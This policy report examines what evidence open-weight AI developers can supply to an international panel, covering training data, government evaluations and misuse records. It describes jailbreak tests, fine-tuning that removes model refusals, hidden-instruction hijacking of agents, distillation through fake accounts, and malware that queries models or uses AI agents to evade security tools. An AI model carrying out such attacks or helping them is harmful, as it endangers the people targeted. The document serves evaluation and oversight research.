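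Because of the lawsuit, public court files now contain more about how Meta obtained books than its technical papers do. A panel can cite those files without Meta's cooperation. However, the files deal with books because the plaintiffs hold book copyrights, and no plaintiff has sought records of which virology papers Meta filtered out of its training data.

### Copying from other models

For Chinese developers, the most sensitive training data may be the outputs of American models. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, is normal when a company uses its own models or has permission. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their services to build competing models, and neither offers its models in China.

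OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, and it repeated the accusation to US lawmakers in early 2026, but it gave few details in public. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of those exchanges, or less than 1%, according to Particle News' *Anthropic alleges DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax ran 24,000 fake accounts*.

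The accusations against Alibaba are much larger. Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. By September, Anthropic was attributing to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two periods overlap, so adding the totals could count some exchanges twice.

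DeepSeek responded to OpenAI's earlier accusation when *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on the R1 model in September 2025. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model included AI-written text, some of it from OpenAI's models. The denial covered only deliberate copying, and it came before Anthropic published its figures.

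Anthropic can tell from its logs what someone asked Claude, and perhaps who was behind the accounts, but not what the other company did with the answers. The 150,000 exchanges are a tiny amount of data compared with the trillions of tokens in a full training run, but if well chosen they could matter in the later stages of training. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to teach reasoning to a set of smaller models. Anthropic also competes with these companies and has used the episode to argue for tighter American controls on chip exports, which is a reason to want independent evidence. US government agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in September, but, as EconoTimes pointed out in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, neither they nor Anthropic measured how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

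A developer's training-data record could settle whether it distilled Claude, but a panel can't infer much from a refusal to share it, because silence is safer for innocent and guilty developers alike. An innocent developer would have to expose its sources of text and may have copyright problems of its own. A guilty one would confirm an accusation that US agencies have already made and could face sanctions. These risks weaken the logic of unravelling, by which innocent developers should want to show their records and silence should count against the rest.

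### Personal data and the recipe

Training data contains names, addresses, medical stories and arguments that people posted online without expecting a machine to learn from them. *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, warns that models may memorise sensitive material and that releasing the models can expose it, but publishing the training data would expose all of that material. A panel that received a copy would also have to comply with privacy law, and most panels have no staff or secure computers for that.

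The legal risk is greatest for data from a developer's own users. Meta began training on public posts by adults in the European Union in May 2025, after a German court refused to stop it. Italy's data protection authority restricted DeepSeek's handling of Italians' data in January 2025 because it found the company's answers about its practices inadequate. In September 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed live customer conversations through Claude, some containing sensitive information, and trained on the replies. If this is true, a complete record of their training data would interest privacy regulators as well as Anthropic.

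Privacy is a good reason not to hand over raw text, but it cannot justify withholding a list of websites or the share of each language, which identify nobody. The competitive value of the data mixture better explains why developers withhold these. Meta's Llama 3 paper describes training small models on different mixtures and using the results to predict which would work best in a large one. Each failed mixture used computing time, and a rival who saw the final proportions could skip most of the search. The rival would gain less from a description of the filters for biological hazards, since these filters do not make a model better at the tasks customers pay for.

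*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) accepts that competition and privacy may be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of a model, but argues that developers who do so should be more precise about what their "open" release includes. If developers listed each part of the record as published, withheld or nonexistent, a panel would also know which evidence exists.

### The European Union's public summary

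The European Commission's template for a public summary of training content, issued in July 2025 under the EU's AI Act, is the closest thing to a compulsory list of training data. It applies to providers of general-purpose models in the EU market, including those that release weights under free licences.

In the first of the template's three parts, the provider identifies itself and the model and describes the data in general terms, including its types, languages and approximate size. The size ranges are very broad. For text, the middle range runs from one billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two providers could tick the same box with datasets that differ in size by a factor of 10,000.

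The second part covers sources. Providers must name large public datasets and describe the websites they collected data from, listing the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers must also state whether they used licensed data and data from their users, and name the models on the market that generated synthetic data for them. Naming these models honestly would reveal the distillation that Anthropic alleges. In the third part, providers must explain how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

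Providers still do not have to list individual works, disclose the exact proportions or name the publishers that licensed data to them. The Commission chose this level of detail to protect trade secrets while helping copyright holders and others exercise their rights. A panel could use the summary to compare languages and the main types of source, but not to check whether a test had leaked into the training data. The statement on illegal content need not cover biology content that is hazardous but lawful.

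It is hard to tell which of the four companies have published a summary, because each provider posts its own online and there is no central register. A company without one has not necessarily broken the rules, since providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. This grace period covers Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's first Qwen3 models and DeepSeek's original R1, but not Mistral Large 3, which came out in December 2025.

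### Who can afford to release the data

A few organisations publish nearly everything. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, releases its OLMo models with their training data, code and intermediate versions. Its first large dataset, Dolma, contained about three trillion tokens from web pages, scientific papers, code, Wikipedia and other sources. Ai2 also offers a tool that finds passages in the training data matching a model's answer. Anyone can search the data for leaked test questions or hazardous material, which makes most of the requests in the table above unnecessary.

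Ai2 can do this because it does not depend on selling models. It began with money from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, and in 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip company Nvidia committed $152 million to a project it leads to build open models for science. Ai2 wants competitors to copy its data mixture, so K is close to zero, and much of its purpose is to earn credibility with researchers. It also limited its legal exposure by choosing its sources with publication in mind. For example, the books in Dolma came from Project Gutenberg, which mostly offers works whose US copyright has expired.

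Some legal risk remains because the web pages in such a dataset include copyrighted text. Independent researchers published Books3, a less cautious release, in 2020, and an anti-piracy group had it taken offline in 2023.

Meta and Alibaba could not simply follow Ai2's example with their existing models. They cannot republish licensed text or their users' messages, and they cannot change which books an old model was trained on. They could build a future model from publishable data, but would have to give up sources that their rivals still use. The largest OLMo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek-V3, so OLMo does not show how much a leading developer would lose.

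### Confidential access when the danger is a court

Confidential access, through reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements, would lower c, the chance that a rival learns something. It would lower L, the developer's legal exposure, much less, because a private agreement does not override a court order.

The main problem is that the developer keeps its own copy of whatever it showed the panel, and a court can order the developer to produce it. The panel's copy is a smaller problem. Plaintiffs do look for evidence outside the company they are suing, and those in three cases against Meta demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. A magistrate judge denied the demand in September 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026). The UN Panel's copy might be better protected still, because a 1946 convention makes the UN's archives inviolable.

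A court could demand the underlying records even if the developer never shared them with a panel, so sharing them adds legal risk mainly in other ways. The panel's report may alert copyright holders who did not know they had a claim. A summary written for the panel is a new document, and a careless sentence in it may look like an admission of wrongdoing. A developer that shares its lawyers' advice may also lose the right to withhold that advice from opponents in court. In 2012, the federal appeals court that covers California held in *In re Pacific Pictures* that a party who had given privileged documents to the government could no longer withhold them from the other side in a lawsuit.

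These additions are smallest for evidence that plaintiffs already have. Meta would risk little by discussing the LibGen downloads described in the 2025 opinion, and a panel would learn little beyond what is in that opinion. For Muse, or for a developer that no author has yet sued, a disclosure could prompt the first lawsuit. DeepSeek and Alibaba have another reason for caution. American plaintiffs would find it hard to obtain records held in China, and a report based on those records would give them some of the information they contain.

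Confidentiality can also fail. In the same October order that required Meta to name its decision-makers, the magistrate judge told the plaintiffs to destroy unredacted copies of Meta's licence with Fox Corporation, which they had received by mistake. The mistake happened under court supervision, where lawyers on both sides could be punished for misusing the document.

A panel would do better to ask developers questions about their training data than to request documents. To check for leaked test questions, it could send the test to the developer, whose staff would search the data and return the number of matches while an independent auditor watched. Without the auditor, a developer could search only part of the data and report a misleadingly low number. The count would not reveal where the text came from. Questions about languages and about filters for biological hazards are similarly safe,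 because the answers need not identify any copyrighted work.

The same approach does not work for a list of books or a log of another company's model outputs, because an opponent would want the answer itself. Only a legal protection such as a safe harbour would lower L for those, and a panel cannot grant one.

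## Internal evaluations: what outsiders can retest and what only the developer knows

Outsiders cannot reconstruct training data from a model's weights, but they can use the weights to repeat many of the developer's internal evaluations. This may reduce a panel's need for the developer's help, but outsiders can test only the version the developer chose to release, and usually only after its release.

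### What a weight release lets outsiders test

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make that word more precise, and they consider an evaluator's access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the evaluator can see everything inside the model and fine-tune it.

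| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

A published open-weight model does not fit any of these levels, because everyone has the model access of AL3 but the developer may provide no more information than under AL1. Evaluators start after the release but can take as long as they like. They often have little time with closed models. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

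Outsiders can run four main kinds of test on a released model, including capability benchmarks and refusal tests. Capability benchmarks are sets of tasks, such as science questions or programming problems, that software can usually mark. In refusal tests, evaluators send harmful requests, sometimes with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), and count how often the model complies. Evaluators can run both on a closed model through its paid service, but the developer's filters may block some requests. With downloaded weights, another laboratory can repeat either test years later on exactly the same model.

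Researchers with the weights can also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for signs that it recognises a test. They can also fine-tune the model and test it again. This is the most important test of an open-weight model's safeguards, because an attacker can fine-tune the model too.

### Government tests without the developer's help

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published some of the most detailed tests of Chinese open-weight models. CAISI downloads the weights and runs the models on its own cloud servers, so it does not need the developer's cooperation.

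In an evaluation published in May, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects, which it chose before seeing the results. Two of them, PortBench and a restricted part of ARC-AGI-2, were not public, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on the answers. In PortBench, a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles. The table shows five of the nine results.

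| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (restricted part) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32%, estimated from a subset | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI concluded that V4 was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's figures were not necessarily wrong, and CAISI reproduced the GPQA-Diamond score. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of tests, since V4 did worse on several that DeepSeek had not reported.

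To estimate the lag, CAISI borrowed a method from the marking of school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Software then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 means its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

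A single scale hides differences between subjects. CAISI gave each of the five subjects equal weight. DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, so giving mathematics more weight would have produced a shorter lag. For a panel concerned about cyberattacks, the cybersecurity score is more useful than the average.

CAISI can also supply results that the developer has not published. When the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported no benchmark results on cyberattacks, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which someone hides instructions for an AI agent in an email or document. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered all three. The model refused most of the openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked for a working exploit without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology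 questions than the American models did. However, all the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried failed. Z.ai could have published that last result to its advantage, so it did not leave out only bad news.

Some test results would be politically difficult for a developer to publish. CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Its answers agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. In the cost model, the political cost N of publishing these figures could be very high for Moonshot, but it did not affect CAISI.

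The later Kimi K3 shows how much harder testing is without the weights. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) explained that they could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on one benchmark of 41 tasks, on which it scored 32%. In a separate test, K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not prevent it from trying.

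### Objections to the government tests

Scores depend on how evaluators run a model. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. It scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of developing software exploits. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI scored the same model at 24%, probably because the set-up was different. A developer usually knows better than anyone how to get the best performance from its model, so an outsider working alone may underestimate what the model can do.

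CAISI also did not test copies of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, although such copies are the greatest danger of open weights. It described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Its biology test measured whether answers were detailed, but not whether they were correct. A panel could learn from these results that GLM-5.2 answers too many sensitive questions, but not how much the answers would help someone make a weapon.

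An international panel that relies on CAISI for its knowledge of Chinese models also replaces dependence on a developer with dependence on a rival government. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof of American dominance and warned against relying on foreign AI. CAISI's non-public benchmarks keep the answers out of training data, but they also prevent Chinese researchers from checking the scores. This is no reason to reject the results, and outsiders can repeat the public benchmarks with the same weights. Joint tests with Britain, like the one on Kimi K3, help a little, but Britain is an American ally.

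### What only the developer knows

By the time of a release, the developer knows which safeguards failed, how the model behaved before safety training and whether any warning caused a delay. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), which covers a closed model, describes some evidence of this kind. Meta tested up to three versions: the model alone, the model with the filters and other protections of Meta's service, and a "helpful-only" variant that had not learned to refuse. Testing the helpful-only variant shows what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. With open weights, outsiders can try to make their own helpful-only variant by fine-tuning, but if it fails a capability test, the reason might be only that they trained it badly.

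The Muse Spark report also discloses a weakness in an earlier model. On one jailbreak test, attacks succeeded 25.2% of the time against Muse Spark 1.0 and 0.5% against version 1.1. Meta published this comparison when it had a better model, which replaced the old one in its Meta AI assistant. An open-weight developer in the same position could release a safer version, but anyone could keep using the weaker one. The developer therefore has more to lose by revealing a weakness, even after correcting it.

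Studies with human participants are expensive for outsiders to replace. In an "uplift" study, researchers compare how well one group does a task with the model's help and another does it without. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 described such a study, in which pairs of people spent six hours planning fictitious chemical or biological attacks, and reported no significant benefit from using the model. Anyone can now download Llama 3 and run a similar study, so the main obstacles are money, suitable participants and ethical approval. For an unreleased model, only the developer and those it invites can run one.

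The thresholds and reasoning behind a release are the hardest for outsiders to recover. A test score does not show what result would have led the developer to withhold the weights, who made the decision, or whether the company's own testers disagreed. Rivals would gain little from knowing this, so the competitive cost K is low. Legal exposure L is a bigger concern, especially if managers overruled a warning.

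### Muse Spark Open's safety claims

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model for programming and agentic work, on 15 October 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) says the company gave the model additional safety training because open weights raise concerns of their own. It reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and says the model met the release thresholds in Meta's internal framework. It gives no figures for these safety claims, but refers readers to the model card for detailed results and says a full evaluation report will be "available soon".

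Meta's findings from three months earlier make the claim harder to interpret. In July, Meta judged that Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from the same family, reached its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and it could not rule out the same for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if its abilities could contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" after adding several safeguards, which included training the model to refuse but also deterring persistent misuse and examining patterns in users' activity over time.

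Meta cannot monitor people who run Muse Spark Open on their own computers, and these users can remove any filter placed around the model. The additional safety training comes with the weights, but fine-tuning can weaken it. If the open model is about as capable as version 1.1, Meta must have judged its risk acceptable without some of the protections it used for the closed model.

Meta could have reached that judgement in several ways. It might have made the open model less capable in dangerous subjects, or shown that its safety training survives a serious attempt at fine-tuning. It might also have compared the weapons-related help the model gives with what other open models already provide. Or the thresholds might have changed. The July report used the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, whereas the October announcement referred to the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

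Outsiders who have the weights can investigate the first two explanations by testing the model's dangerous abilities and measuring how much fine-tuning its safeguards survive, but they cannot learn from these tests which argument persuaded Meta. A company can run sound tests and still apply an unreasonable threshold, so a panel would need to see both the tests and the threshold.

Meta promised this kind of explanation in *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI*, published in April 2026, which said Meta's safety reports would include the rationale for its deployment decisions and the remaining limitations. Meta documented the release of Muse Spark Open better than that of Llama 4 in 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, it published no assessment of Llama 4 against its own safety framework, though the framework did not commit it to do so. But Meta released Muse Spark Open's weights in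 October, before the full report, so outsiders could not examine its reasons in time to affect the decision.

*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta has also kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. If Muse Wonder's safety tests contributed to that choice, comparing them with the results for Muse Spark Open could show which test results lead Meta to keep a model closed. Outsiders cannot make that comparison using only the weights of Muse Spark Open.

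### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI, which keeps its main models closed, provided one of the most informative disclosures about an open-weight release. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger of the two models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, the ordinary version stayed below the company's "High" capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. This result would have been enough for a closed model that users could not change.

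OpenAI also had to consider that people would modify an open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how its researchers trained versions of gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The modified versions generally performed worse than o3, which was below the "High" threshold. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models but would not advance them substantially. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

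A panel can learn more from this study than from an ordinary refusal test because it links a realistic threat, a threshold and a decision. Outsiders with enough money could also attempt the fine-tuning themselves and challenge the result. Three groups of outside experts reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, which made the study more credible, although OpenAI still chose the thresholds and ran the tests. The estimate depends on the training methods of 2025, so the same weights could become more dangerous than OpenAI expected if attackers later find better methods.

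The study does not prove that open-weight developers would generally share such evidence. OpenAI already had the tests, the specialists and a closed model for comparison, so the study required relatively few additional resources. The result was also favourable. If a modified version had crossed the threshold, OpenAI could have cancelled the release without explaining why, and the public might never have learned of the study. A panel that looked only at published worst-case studies would therefore see a sample skewed towards models that passed.

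### What peer review drew out of DeepSeek

DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, with a 22-page preprint that described how it trained the model and reported scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The preprint contained almost nothing about safety tests. It did mention that safety training made R1 refuse some questions on a Chinese knowledge test, and that R1 would have scored above 70% without this training. Only DeepSeek could have known that score, because it released only the version with the safety training.

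*Nature* published a revised paper that September with a long supplement that included a safety report. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, roughly comparable to that of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and considerably higher with a separate risk-control system. It acknowledged that jailbreaks could get dangerous material out of the model and that fine-tuning could undo its protections. It also revealed that turning its existing V3 model into R1 had cost about $294,000 in computing time. With the paper, *Nature* published DeepSeek's replies and the reviewers' comments, which included questions about safety testing and distillation.

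The reviewers could not compel DeepSeek to answer, but *Nature* could have declined to publish the paper. DeepSeek probably gained more from having the first major language model to pass the journal's peer review than it lost by answering. In the cost model, the credibility gain G was large. An international panel gives a company much less recognition for contributing evidence, particularly if the panel combines that evidence with other contributors'. K had also fallen, because competitors had already studied R1 closely in the eight months since its release.

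The additional evidence still had limits. The safety report mainly measured whether the model complied with harmful requests, not how much it would help a capable attacker. The risk-control system protects only DeepSeek's own service, so people who run the weights themselves lack that protection unless they build something similar. DeepSeek also gave no threshold at which it would have withheld the model. The reviewers obtained a useful account of the release, but it had happened months before, so they could not have used the account to recommend a delay.

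### Whether panels need these developers less or more

There is a strong case that panels need less help from open-weight developers to establish facts about released models. Without negotiating access or letting the developer choose the tests, CAISI learned things about GLM-5.2 that Z.ai had not reported and corrected an overly favourable picture of DeepSeek V4. If a panel wants to know how well a released model programs or how easily it complies with harmful requests, independent tests are usually better evidence than the developer's own.

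But only some outsiders can run these tests well. Evaluating DeepSeek V4 took advanced chips, specialist staff and non-public benchmarks, so the UN Panel depends on a few national institutes and research groups to choose which models to examine. Their independent testing means the panel needs less help from developers, but it doesn't make the panel self-sufficient.

Panels arguably need evidence from open-weight developers more than from closed ones, because testing mistakes are harder to correct after the weights are released. Charnock and colleagues call a test that misses a dangerous ability a false negative. If someone later finds that ability in a closed model, the developer can add a filter, restrict access or replace the model. Özcan and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall copies of released weights. Later findings by outsiders can still help people prepare for misuse,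 but the quality of the developer's own tests before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

Panels need open-weight developers less for measurements that anyone can repeat, and more for pre-release results and the reasons behind the release. Developers are least willing to share this second kind of evidence before a release, when it would be most useful, because rivals could learn about the coming model and a worrying result could delay it. After the release, sharing is less risky for the developer, but the decision is final.

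This timing would be a serious problem for a regulator that had to approve releases, but it matters less to the UN Panel, which approves none. A developer's past decisions are useful to the panel mainly as evidence of how well the developer judges risk. The panel could compare what a company believed before several releases with what independent testers found afterwards. A developer that had repeatedly underestimated its models would deserve less trust about the next one, even if the weights of every earlier model were public.

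## Misuse records: what a developer can see after release

Misuse records show how some people actually misused a model after its release, which earlier tests can only estimate. Whether anyone keeps these records, and who holds them, depends on where people run the model.

### Where the model runs and who keeps the logs

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that producers of open-weight models cannot monitor how people use them or intervene against misuse. This is true of downloaded copies but not of the companies' own services. Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba all run apps or paid interfaces that generate logs and abuse reports, as ChatGPT does. Elsewhere the Panel is more careful and says only that awareness is lower for models that people can download and use out of the producer's sight.

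| Where the model runs | Who holds the logs | How long they last | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's first-party service | The developer | As its policy sets, often 30 days for paid interfaces | Prompts, answers, account details and abuse reports |
| Another company's cloud | The cloud company, its customer or nobody | As the host or customer chooses | Usually no prompts or answers |
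| A private machine | Whoever runs the machine | As long as that person likes | Nothing |

Developers keep records from their own services for different lengths of time. In 2025, OpenAI and Mistral kept requests to their paid interfaces for 30 days by default to check for abuse, while DeepSeek's privacy policy set no fixed period. A panel that asks in May about misuse in January may therefore find that the ordinary logs are gone and only the files of completed investigations remain.

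On other companies' clouds, the developer often sees nothing, even if it has a contract with the host. Amazon told customers of Bedrock, its service for running AI models, that it did not store their prompts by default and did not show them to the models' developers. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, by Stanford University's research centre CRFM, lists six companies or services through which customers could use the closed model Mistral Medium 3. It notes that Mistral's terms explain how it handles data from its own services but don't cover the cloud providers. Mistral also offered to install the model on customers' own systems. Closed weights therefore don't guarantee that the developer can see how people use a model.

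A host doesn't need a contract with the developer to serve an open-weight model. *AI openness* lists several companies, including Replicate and Deep Infra, that only serve models developed by others. The developer may not know how much traffic such a host handles. Alibaba is unusual because it develops models and also runs a large cloud business. That business offers DeepSeek's models alongside Alibaba's own, so Alibaba may hold logs that DeepSeek lacks.

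Many programs for running models locally save the user's conversations, so there are sometimes records on private computers too. But the only people likely to read them are the user and any police who seize the computer.

Even on a first-party service, the developer sees only part of what an abuser does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, so the activity appeared under the names of the keys' real owners. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) reports that attackers often divide their work among several companies' models. Each company then sees a fragment that looks harmless on its own, such as a request for a polite email.

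### How a developer's own logs can mislead

An invented example shows how far a developer's logs can differ from the truth. Suppose that its first-party service handles 20% of all requests to a model, and its investigators find one abusive request in every 10,000. Clouds and private machines handle the other 80%. The rate there is five in 10,000, but nobody measures it. The true rate is the average of the two, weighted by their shares of use:

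0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2 abusive requests per 10,000

The developer's logs undercount misuse about fourfold. If people sent the model 100 million requests, 42,000 would be abusive, and the developer would have found 2,000 of them.

Better detection on the first-party service would hardly change the result, because most of the error comes from use that the developer cannot see. If the investigators had missed half the abuse on the service, the true rate there would be two in 10,000, and the overall rate would rise only from 4.2 to 4.4 in 10,000.

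There is good reason to expect more abuse elsewhere, because a first-party service can filter requests and ban accounts, which encourages determined abusers to leave. But a company that runs a model privately to summarise invoices may send it millions of harmless requests. If the rate elsewhere were only 0.5 in 10,000, the true overall rate would be 0.6 in 10,000, and the developer's logs would overstate misuse. The developer would report one in 10,000 whether abuse was more or less common elsewhere.

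A fall in a developer's measured misuse rate can also mislead, because banned abusers may have switched to downloaded copies and kept misusing the model. Meta finds that enforcement on its social networks similarly tends to displace threats and rarely eliminates them.

To correct the figure, a panel would need to know the developer's share of total use and the rate of abuse elsewhere. The developer can supply only its own volume of use, which it often keeps secret. Stanford CRFM found no information on Mistral Medium 3's usage through any channel.

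### What the companies have published

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the most about misuse of their models, mainly as case studies. Anthropic's September report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. In one case, a Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rebuild the malware until it went undetected. OpenAI has published similar reports several times since February 2025.

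These reports show what attackers try, but not how often they try it. Anthropic says that it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical. In a separate analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample is much larger, but it includes only people Anthropic caught. To estimate a rate of misuse from it, a panel would also need to know the total number of accounts and how many abusers went unnoticed.

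Meta has long reported on abuse of Facebook and Instagram, but it left misuse of its own AI products out of its December 2025 report and promised more later. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, contains its first figures from the Meta AI assistant. Of the prompts that Meta's cyber-misuse filter flagged over about a month, nearly 92% involved developing exploits, about 15% asked for remote access trojans (programs that let an attacker control someone else's computer), and only 1.3% concerned ransomware. The shares add up to more than 100% because the categories overlap.

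Meta does not say how many prompts it flagged or received in total, so a rate cannot be calculated from its figures either. The high share for exploits may partly reflect what the filter detects best, and Meta warns that "what we observe is shaped by where and how we look". The assistant had moved to the closed Muse Spark models in 2026, so the most detailed misuse data from any of the four open-weight developers may not describe an open-weight model.

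Mistral has published much less. According to its abuse form, *Report Content*, the company compiles anonymised, aggregated statistics on the reports it receives. Stanford CRFM gave Mistral no credit for reporting misuse incidents because it was unclear whether or when the company would disclose the results. Anthropic published its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* in February 2026, and OpenAI has published a report for 2025 under the same law, covering matters such as government orders, user notices and complaints. In June 2026, Mistral AI's *How does Mistral comply with the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)?* still listed the company's 2025 report as "coming soon".

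DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear to have published comparable accounts of misuse in 2025 or 2026. Both run large services of their own, so the reason cannot be that they see no use at all. Closed developers also leave a lot out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies' disclosures each year, found that companies were especially opaque about how people use models after release and what effects that use has. The average score across all subjects fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

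### Who has found misuse of open-weight models

People other than the models' developers found the best-documented cases of misuse. In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team described malware called LameHug, which attackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. Once on a victim's computer, the malware used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder model, through an interface run by Hugging Face, to write commands for collecting files. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. Because Alibaba did not run the interface, its own logs probably contain no record of the requests.

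Security companies have found other cases. Recorded Future reported in September 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was generating articles with modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers. In June 2025, Cato Networks examined a hacking chatbot sold under the name WormGPT and got it to reveal its instructions, which mentioned Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral. Such findings need checking, because security companies can misjudge what they have found. In August 2025, ESET announced that it had discovered ransomware powered by OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, but the program was a prototype by researchers at New York University.

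Some evidence comes from the logs of closed developers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish reports on covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign politicians. One report claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own computers. OpenAI matched some of the campaigns to posts online but could not confirm which models the teams had used. If the claim is true, DeepSeek and Alibaba could not have seen this use, and the public learned of it only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the reports.

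The same case suggests that a refusal by one service may achieve little. ChatGPT declined to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. Within weeks, the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT, though not necessarily with an open-weight model.

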